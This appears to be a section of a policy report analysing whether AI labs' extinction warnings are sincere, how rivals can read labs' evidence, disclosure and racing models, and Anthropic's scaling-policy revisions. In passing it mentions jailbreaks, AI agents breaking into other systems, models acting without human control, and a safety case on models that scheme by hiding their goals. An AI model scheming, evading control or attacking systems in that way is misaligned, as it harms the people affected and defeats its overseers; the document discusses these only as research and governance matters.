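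Lobbying seems to follow business models. *Open (for Business)*, a paper quoted in a reader's comment on an article by the journalist Garrison Lovely, describes how two organisations with close ties to Microsoft took different positions on open-source AI. GitHub, which depends on open-source development, argued against regulating open-source AI, while OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, argued that models above a certain threshold should not be open.

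*Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (Lovely, 2024) contains the best evidence against a simple version of the capture story, in which AI companies raise the alarm in order to win regulation. When California legislators proposed binding AI safety rules in a bill called SB 1047, Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it. Companies that wanted regulation would have had reason to support this first serious attempt. This doesn't rule out a subtler version, in which labs want rules that they write themselves. The experts and former officials who spoke to the Associated Press in 2026 thought the companies were trying to set the terms for their own safety protocols. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years.

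### Worried people with nothing to sell

Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the industry itself. If labs had invented the danger, people outside them should be less worried than people inside. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that such accounts are plainly false, mainly because experts without ties to the companies are just as concerned and the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies.

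For the first point he relies on a 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted AI safety research to get more priority.

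The surveyors described their methods in detail for the previous round, in 2023, and say the other rounds were very similar. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports 2,778 responses that year. The team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues, and AI Impacts counted 18,459 working email addresses, for a response rate of 15%. The survey used three versions of the extinction question, one of them limited to the next hundred years, and the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the version. Part of the apparent rise between 2023 and 2024 could therefore be due to people quoting different versions.

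Since 85% of researchers did not answer, the anxious ones may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt a large effect. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. People who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%, as the whole group. As a rough calculation, if half of respondents give a figure of 10% or more, and such people were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share among all the researchers would still be one third. If they were three times as likely, it would be one quarter.

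Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 survey framed its questions. Several wordings drew similar answers, which partly addresses this criticism, but every wording still raised the idea of extinction or something close to it. AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. It defends them as evidence that many AI researchers do not think the technology is safe, which is a weaker but much better supported claim.

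The survey also doesn't fully support Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders. It shows that concern is common among academics, but the 2023 median of at least 5% in both industry and academia rules out only the possibility that academics see almost no danger. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) similarly reported that, in a more recent survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

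Individual experts are harder to classify. Alexander cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, as unaffiliated with any major AI company, though Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he left to warn about the danger. Alexander also mentions Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (September 2026) reported that Christiano now saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, which suggests that alarm is not the obvious way to sell AI.

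These people's estimates also measure different things, which matters to anyone who wants to compare a lab's number with theirs.

| Who | Estimate | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 50% | AI destroys humanity; no date given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within the next decade |
| Paul Christiano | 50% | "Doom" shortly after AI reaches human level |
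| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly OpenAI | About 80% | AI kills everyone |
| Median researcher, 2023 survey | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | Extinction, or severe and permanent disempowerment |

Most academics haven't seen the labs' unpublished test results, and some may have become worried because the labs sounded worried. Academics' concern shows that a well-informed person can reasonably fear AI without a financial stake in it, but it can't confirm that a particular lab's private evidence is as alarming as the lab suggests.

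### Executives who say there is little to fear

Lovely examined what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. At the end of 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Elon Musk was the only current leader of one who had said explicitly that AI threatens human existence. If frightening people were good for business, the other leaders should have been doing it too.

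Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it. When asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose "more hysterical". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in February 2023 that runaway AI would be a real problem if it happened, but that June he said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast.

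According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. This is a clear case of a company wanting less alarm because of how regulators might react. But it doesn't show that Zuckerberg privately believed the danger was large, since he may have thought Musk's warnings were both false and bad for business.

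Most of these executives work for companies that sell chips, phones or cloud services and have no need to seem uniquely responsible, so one would expect them to stay silent anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a different market position, and a message that would hurt Amazon could help them. Lovely's evidence therefore refutes the idea that all of "Big Tech" promotes extinction fears, but it is less relevant to the two companies that critics mostly have in mind.

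Testimony from inside those two companies fills part of the gap. Coxon, who had worked at both, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, whom Newport quotes, said that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Both men are worried about AI, so they may hear more of these conversations than colleagues who aren't. Still, Coxon's claim that his former employers understate the danger does little to benefit them.

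According to the record on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was demonstrably false to call concerns about AI's dangers a public relations stunt, because they go back decades. But he allowed that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to hype a product.

### Two leaders, 2013 to 2026

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the best example of Alexander's second point. In October 2013 he joined a long discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and others about how to prevent superintelligent AI from destroying humanity. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In a 2017 podcast, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he worried that a growing number of organisations would have to cooperate on safety. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley,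 who proposed a coalition of labs to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

Sam Altman of OpenAI also warned of the danger early, writing in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This is weaker evidence than Amodei's case, because Altman helped to found OpenAI later that year and its founders used the danger to justify competing with DeepMind. His warning may therefore have helped to launch the company.

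In May 2023 both men and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement is a single sentence asking the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called the signatories a historic coalition.

The sentence gives no probability or date and does not ask any company to act. Two months earlier, Altman had declined to sign an open letter that asked for a six-month pause, and Fortune (2023) noted that he had criticised it for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed. The shorter statement had even less detail, but signing it committed a signatory to much less. A rival could learn from it that three heads of leading labs were willing to describe extinction as a serious possibility, but not how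 likely they thought it was, because someone who put the chance at 1% could have signed as comfortably as someone who put it at 50%.

Both leaders then sounded more optimistic. In an interview shortly before his brief removal from OpenAI in November 2023, Altman said he didn't think everyone would go extinct and that the world was heading for its best period ever. His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* doesn't mention extinction, and the only drawback it specifies is change in the labour market. A month later Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely attributes the change mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as the companies grew, though he allows that the two men may have changed their minds.

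By autumn 2026 the tone had reversed. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan signed the July petition by lab employees, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described a real risk that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control them. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for the industry to moderate its pace. He and Altman both said the most advanced American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

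The Associated Press linked this alarm to the companies' planned stock-market listings and the American midterm elections. Lovely had cited investors to explain why the same leaders sounded calmer in 2024. Investors could have wanted reassurance in one year and a demonstration of power in the other, but an explanation that can account for either tone is hard to test. The timing also fits a second explanation, the run of incidents in which AI agents broke into other systems. Those incidents would affect the leaders' private beliefs as well as their public statements.

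### What a rival could infer

How much a rival can learn from a lab's public warning depends on the lab's motive for issuing it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the lab's leaders privately consider the danger serious, and leaders who do would issue a warning 90% of the time. If unworried leaders would warn only 20% of the time, a warning raises the rival's confidence that the leaders are worried to 82%. If unworried leaders would warn 60% of the time because warnings are good for business, a warning raises that confidence only to 60%.

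The same reasoning applies to silence. In that second case, the rival's confidence would fall to 20% if the lab never warned anyone. But at a chip maker, where worried leaders might stay quiet 80% of the time and unworried ones 95%, silence would lower it only to about 46%. A rival should therefore infer much less from Huang's microwave oven remark than from the same remark by Amodei.

The oldest statements are the best evidence of sincerity, because Amodei had so little to gain in 2013. But he has seen over a decade of new evidence since then, so they are weak evidence of his current estimate. Recent statements could reflect the latest tests, but they also reach investors, voters and officials. A change in tone is useful evidence mainly when it goes against the speaker's interests at the time. For example, a warning that annoys a White House opposed to regulation is better evidence of belief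 than one that pleases a public already in favour of slowing down.

A rival lab that read the whole record could be fairly confident that Amodei's concern about extinction didn't begin as marketing, and somewhat less confident about Altman's. But it couldn't tell whether either man now puts the risk at 3% or 30%, so it would have no figure to average. It also couldn't count their statements as votes on launching the next model, because a general warning about AI doesn't show whether the speaker would launch it.

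## Why do labs not simply show each other their evidence?

A lab's public warnings give its rivals no usable figure for the risk, but the lab also holds test results, incident logs and records of models misbehaving. A rival that saw this material could judge the danger for itself. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, someone who can withhold evidence but can't fake it will reveal all of it, because listeners treat silence as bad news. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, calls this the unravelling result and works out when it holds.

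### How silence gives a lab away

Suppose a lab has tested its new model and wants everyone to think the model is safe. The results point to a 1%, 20% or 30% risk of catastrophe, which listeners consider equally likely beforehand. If the lab stayed silent whatever it found, listeners would assume the average, 17%. A lab with the 1% result would therefore show it. Listeners who expect this will take silence to mean 20% or 30% and assume 25%, so a lab with the 20% result will show it too. Only a lab with the 30% result still has a reason to stay silent, so listeners can infer that result from its silence.

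The argument reverses for a lab that wants to alarm its rival. A lab with a 30% result discloses it first, then a lab with a 20% result does, and the rival takes silence to mean 1%. Either way, the rival learns the lab's result without having to trust the lab. It would have learned nothing from unverifiable claims by a lab that always wants the same response.

### Where the unravelling stops

Disclosure usually harms whoever discloses, and Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that this harm can lead some to stay silent while others disclose. Suppose that showing its results hurts a lab as much as a 12-point rise in the risk that listeners perceive. A lab with the 1% result still shows it, because the combined effect is as bad as a perceived risk of 13%, while silence would lead listeners to assume 17% or more. A lab with the 20% result stays silent, because showing it would be as bad as a perceived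 risk of 32%, which is worse than being taken for a lab with the 30% result. Listeners then can't tell those two labs apart.

Ronald Dye's 1985 model removes a different condition, that listeners know the evidence exists. If listeners think there is an even chance that a lab never ran the tests, the lab with the 30% result can stay silent and be mistaken for one with nothing to show. Listeners then put the risk at a silent lab at about 20%. If they think there is only a one-in-four chance that the tests took place, the lab with the 20% result stays silent too. This gives a lab a reason not to look for bad news. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

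Unravelling also requires the lab to want all its audiences to see the risk as high, or all of them to see it as low. A rival that thinks the lab wants to frighten it will take silence as a sign of low risk, while customers who think the lab wants to reassure them will take the same silence as a sign of high risk. If the lab gains as much from frightening the rival as it loses from frightening customers, public disclosure brings it no net benefit at any level of risk, so unravelling never starts. Showing the evidence to the rival in private would help, provided it stays private.

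Even with complete disclosure, a lab's documents can prove what a model did in a test but not how likely a catastrophe is. Wu studies how partial proof combines with unverifiable claims, using the example of a job applicant whose degree proves that he is skilled, but not whether in finance or accounting. Neither the degree nor his claim about his field gets him an offer on its own, but together they can, even though accountants sometimes claim to be financial analysts because finance pays better. A lab's test results are like the degree, while its interpretation of them is still cheap talk, like the applicant's claim about his field.

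### What labs have reason to hide

Kolt and colleagues list four worries that keep developers from reporting safety information: losing intellectual property, damaging their reputation, facing legal liability, and getting no reports from competitors in return. Losing intellectual property is the most familiar worry. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. A rival could have used those details to judge the model's dangers, but also to copy it.

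Some findings would help attackers. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, is strong evidence that the safeguards are weak, but anyone who obtains it can use it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body where six large American companies exchange safety information, has developed material on prompts that could serve either biological research or an attack. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, describes some of the tools the Forum hopes to share as too sensitive for public release.

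Sharing evidence with more recipients also creates more ways for secrets to leak. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which people play governments and AI companies racing to build advanced AI. Theft was among the most common events, and players often stole model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down. The companies in the game also tended to stress safety to governments while neglecting it internally. These findings come from facilitators' recollections of people playing roles, so they show what players find tempting, not how often real labs behave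 this way.

Anything a lab writes to a rival may later be used in court. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put years of private emails among the company's founders into the public record in 2024. If a lab told a competitor in a memo that its own model looked dangerous and then released the model, the memo could be used as evidence against it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to penalties or obliges them to report to a regulator. The companies that fund the Forum would benefit from narrow reporting duties, but its prediction follows from the disclosure models regardless of its motive.

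Because the labs are rivals, sharing evidence could also put them at risk under competition law. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an exchange of information can be enough to break it. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who had told each other their recent prices on request, although they had not agreed on what to charge. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone operators, the European Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough to break European law. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

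By this reasoning, a lab can share a jailbreak with fairly little legal risk, because jailbreaks have little to do with prices or output. Telling a competitor that it will delay its next model by three months because of a worrying test is legally riskier, since this reveals future supply. Yet a lab trying to avoid the unilateralist's curse would most want to know whether its rivals have seen a reason to hold back.

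Finally, labs don't release their strongest models right away. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that an unreleased OpenAI model, more powerful than the company's Astra, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A competitor could test OpenAI's released models as much as it liked and still not know that this one existed. This matters for Dye's argument because rivals can't be suspicious about missing test results for a model they have never heard of.

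### What labs do exchange

The main channel is an agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it includes no Chinese developer. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year defining what the companies could share. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

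- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control

Recipients may use the information only for nine listed safety and security purposes, such as improving tests and monitoring. According to the February update, members had exchanged material in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and used it to improve their safeguards. The Forum's May paper also recommends voluntary channels for near misses, which might never meet the threshold for a formal report to the government.

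This is real evidence, and much of it is easy to check, since a company that receives a jailbreak can try it on its own model. It mostly concerns problems that all the members want to fix. A report on a capability of concern might alarm a rival about where the technology is heading, but the agreement doesn't call for members to share their estimates of catastrophic risk or their reasons for launching a model. The Forum has published no account of a company delaying a model because of what another had shown it.

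A comment on the forum GreaterWrong, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, notes that the full agreement isn't public, which makes its enforcement hard to assess. The commenter still expects labs' lawyers and communications staff to approve sharing sensitive research with other labs more readily than sharing it with the public.

Three of the members want to go further. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with its two main competitors, Anthropic and Google, on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to open a standards body without government oversight by early 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026)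 explained that the body is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Such a body could help even if it never shared any test results. If every member had to run an agreed list of tests, rivals would know that the results existed and could no longer mistake a lab that withheld them for one that had never run the tests.

### Two labs with private alarms

A lab may also doubt evidence because a competitor chose to show it. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, studies two competing labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence of danger. The paper argues that racing makes warnings look manipulative, so a lab may ignore evidence of imminent danger if it suspects its rival of inflating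 the risk.

The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. In the trap, labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set their risk threshold for acting too high, and even a compelling warning does not lead them to act together.

A simple example, with invented figures, shows how this can happen. A catastrophe would cost each of two labs 100. Each lab is the source of half the total risk, p, and can remove its half with a safety project that costs 10. A lab that does the project alone also loses 20 by falling behind. Its project is worth 50p to itself, so the decision depends on what it expects of its rival:

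| Situation | A lab gains from the project if | Risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs commit together | 100p > 10 | 10% |
| The rival is already doing its project | 50p > 10 | 20% |
| The rival is still racing | 50p > 30 | 60% |

If both labs are racing and the risk climbs from 5% to 50%, neither has a reason to stop first. If both had already started their projects, they would continue them at any risk above 20%. So at 50%, two labs with the same evidence could be either racing or working on their projects, depending on where they began. Showing each other the evidence wouldn't end the race, because each could accept the 50% figure and still expect the other to race. Each would also need some assurance about what the other will do next.

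The second result is that selective disclosure can destroy trust in shared evidence generally. A lab can make a warning seem more severe by showing only its most alarming evidence, without forging anything. Suppose a test gives an alarming result half the time if a danger is real and a tenth of the time if it isn't, and the rival initially puts the chance of a real danger at 20%. If the lab ran one test and it was alarming, the rival should raise its estimate to 56%. But if the lab ran ten independent tests and would have shown one alarming result whenever it had any, the rival should raise its estimate only to 28%, because ten tests will usually produce at least one alarming result even if there is no danger. A rival that doesn't know how many tests the lab ran can't tell which estimate is right, so it will also suspect an honest lab that has one alarming result.

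The paper's remedy is for the rival to be close to verifying the evidence itself. A lab that can soon repeat an experiment on its own model will find out whether a competitor exaggerated, and the competitor knows this. The paper also examines whether existing warning systems are strategy-proof, meaning that no lab can gain by manipulating them, and offers a simplified way to score warnings. It bases the scoring on a published safety case about AI models that scheme by hiding their real goals. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe.

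This remedy works best between labs of similar ability. A lab two years ahead of the others may see a danger that nobody else can reproduce, which is when its warning would be most valuable and hardest to believe.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

Labs of similar ability have a different problem, because they may take more risks if they discover how close they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that information about capabilities can raise the chance of a disaster.

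In the model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, using the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

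When everyone's capability is public, the leader needs to cut safety only enough to keep the runner-up from overtaking. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up gets (1 − e)s by losing, so it will cut its own safety as far as (1 − e)s to win, but no further. The leader stays ahead if its lead in capability, Δ, is at least the difference between these two safety levels, es. It therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if the lead is larger than e. With e = 1, the chance of disaster is 10% if the lead is 0.9 and 90% if the lead is 0.1.

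When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can afford to be careful because its rivals are probably weaker. A winner takes large risks only if it is weak itself, which requires every other team to be weak too. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Importance of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
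|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest, but a lab can hardly choose not to know its own strength, so the practical choice is between the last two columns. Openness is more dangerous when enmity is high or capability matters a lot, and safer when enmity is low and capability matters little.

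The model assumes the competitor with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If two competitors' scores differ by k, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mk)), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time if m = 1 and 98% of the time if m = 20. They found that public information is less risky than private information except when small leads are highly decisive. Competitors who learn they are far apart compete less, and this benefit usually outweighs the harm from those who learn they are close. Their historical example is the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support it if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

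So whether openness helps AI labs depends partly on whether a lead of a few months would decide the race, which nobody knows. It may also depend on how much competitors already trust each other. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) quotes a two-firm model in which better monitoring can at first make a firm less willing to stop early, because it loses little by waiting to see whether its rival stops.

### Separating danger from capability

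None of this is an argument against sharing information about risk. In the 2013 model, every team already knows exactly how much danger it creates by cutting safety, and the only secret is who is ahead. Real labs are uncertain about both the danger and who is ahead. If a lab learned that a certain training method produces deceptive models, it would have a reason to avoid the method even if it were losing the race.

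Kolt and colleagues try to separate the two kinds of information. Under their proposal, only governments would receive details of how a developer trains and deploys its models. Other developers would receive test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards, but only if they contributed their own. A report on a dangerous incident would describe what happened but omit the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Labs could also report anonymously to each other.

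Labs cannot fully separate safety work from work on capabilities, because a method of controlling a model can also make it more capable. A lab that proves its model can break into a bank shows a rival both that the danger is real and how far the lab has got. The lab could remove the revealing details, but the evidence would then be harder to verify. If it withheld its name, readers could not allow for its bias.

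Sharing the capability itself would have a different effect from revealing who is ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that publish all their capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead by speeding up, and each bears all the danger that its own research adds, so they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In an illustrative version with three labs, a common rule on research would lengthen the most dangerous period from 18 months to 69. But universal publication would also give the findings to attackers, and a lab that held something back could regain its lead.

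A lab could instead share only the test, not the result. A rival that runs the test on its own model can see the danger there without trusting the sender or learning much about the sender's model. This fails when the danger appears only in a model more advanced than the rival's, such as one the leading lab has built but not released.

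## If a lab keeps racing, does that show it does not believe its own warnings?

Labs keep much of their evidence private, but rivals can see what they do. Critics of the industry argue that anyone who truly thought a product might kill everyone would stop building it, so labs that carry on must not believe their own warnings. This reasoning holds only if a lab that believed the warnings would behave differently from one that didn't.

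### Warnings, pledges and results

In one week of September 2026, the labs' words and conduct conflicted. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on a Thursday. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios quoted Alex Bores, a New York legislator, as saying that technology companies had long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Spending had not slowed either. In July, when lab employees were petitioning for a way to slow development, Axios called the industry's building programme the most expensive infrastructure bet in history.

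OpenAI also failed to keep a promise about computing power. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of what it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team that month after both its leaders resigned. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) cites the closure as evidence that racing companies trade safety for speed.

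Companies have kept some other promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. The average score was just over half, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. The scores rely on what companies disclose, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would score badly.

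### Anthropic's promise to pause

The most closely watched promise was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this to mean Anthropic would stop if its safeguards fell behind.

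| Version | Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards weren't ready, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards; allowed six months between tests instead of three |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that its security had to withstand |
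| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause; added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the trust that helps to oversee the company request outside review of risk reports |

Anthropic (2026) admits some failures in its official history of the policy. In 2024 it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The delay is almost no evidence of what Anthropic believed. The weak tests are stronger evidence that it doubted its own warnings, because a lab that expects danger has good reason to test properly, but Anthropic reported the problem itself.

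The 2026 rewrite was a much larger change. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company now presents its most demanding safeguards, such as security against theft by the most capable states, as recommendations for the whole industry. It kept its existing protections and promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better ones if the cost was similar. Anthropic justified the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

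Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also wanted to remove a source of pressure on Anthropic's risk judgments. If Anthropic had declared that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone. He thought this could badly damage the company and would bring the public little benefit. He therefore felt enormous pressure within the company to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities, or that its safeguards would be strong enough in time. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments.

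Two weeks before rewriting its policy, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It also said that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than the company would like. The new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one, at which AI would double the pace of AI progress.

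On Karnofsky's account, a promise to pause can make a lab's risk judgments less believable to a rival. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and that the lab never reports a crossing that hasn't happened. If the lab would report a real crossing 90% of the time and it announces that the model is below the threshold, there is still a 9% chance that the model has crossed it. If pressure from the promise cuts the reporting rate to 50%, that chance rises to 33%.

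In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi treats the policy's rewrite as a matter of trust, since Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund were also rather negative at first. They fault Anthropic for letting people think the commitment was binding, but they had always doubted that it would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody would keep. Under the new policy, Anthropic could publish a report calling the risk unacceptably high and explain why it was going ahead anyway. Rivals can therefore infer less than before from a model's release about how dangerous Anthropic thinks the model is.

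### How three worried labs end up racing

Economic models show why a lab might race even if it fully believed its own warnings. Gan considers three labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A lab that devotes a larger share finishes sooner and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. But it leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

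Suppose a lab is deciding whether to take one more month. The delay costs it 0.25% of its expected value because money later is worth less than money now, and another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. The total is 2.75%. But the lab controls only a third of the danger, so its own delay removes only a third of the hazard that a month's delay by all three would remove. It will accept the month only if a joint delay would lower the total hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. In general, with N labs, the bar is

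Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early finish improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. Under a common rule nobody loses ground to a rival and all the labs slow down together, so the bar falls to r, or 0.25%.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
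|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but finishing early wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The danger that a lab's speed poses to others, called the hazard externality, therefore explains only part of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of that gap if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%. These shares are averages over the two orders in which one could remove the two causes.

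Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75% risk, taking both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set κ so that racing labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The 69 months are calculated from the model, which also assumes that each lab picks its research share at the start and never changes it, spends a fixed 5% on safety, and gives no weight to revenue from customers along the way. It also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. Fitting κ to a 50% research share fails if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months or the risk is below about 12%.

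Even as an illustration, the model shows how hard it is to infer a lab's beliefs from its speed. With Gan's value of κ, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by about 2.5. Labs facing the same danger spend 8% of their computing power on research if κ is half that value, 50% at that value, and 95%, the most the model allows, if κ is twice that value.

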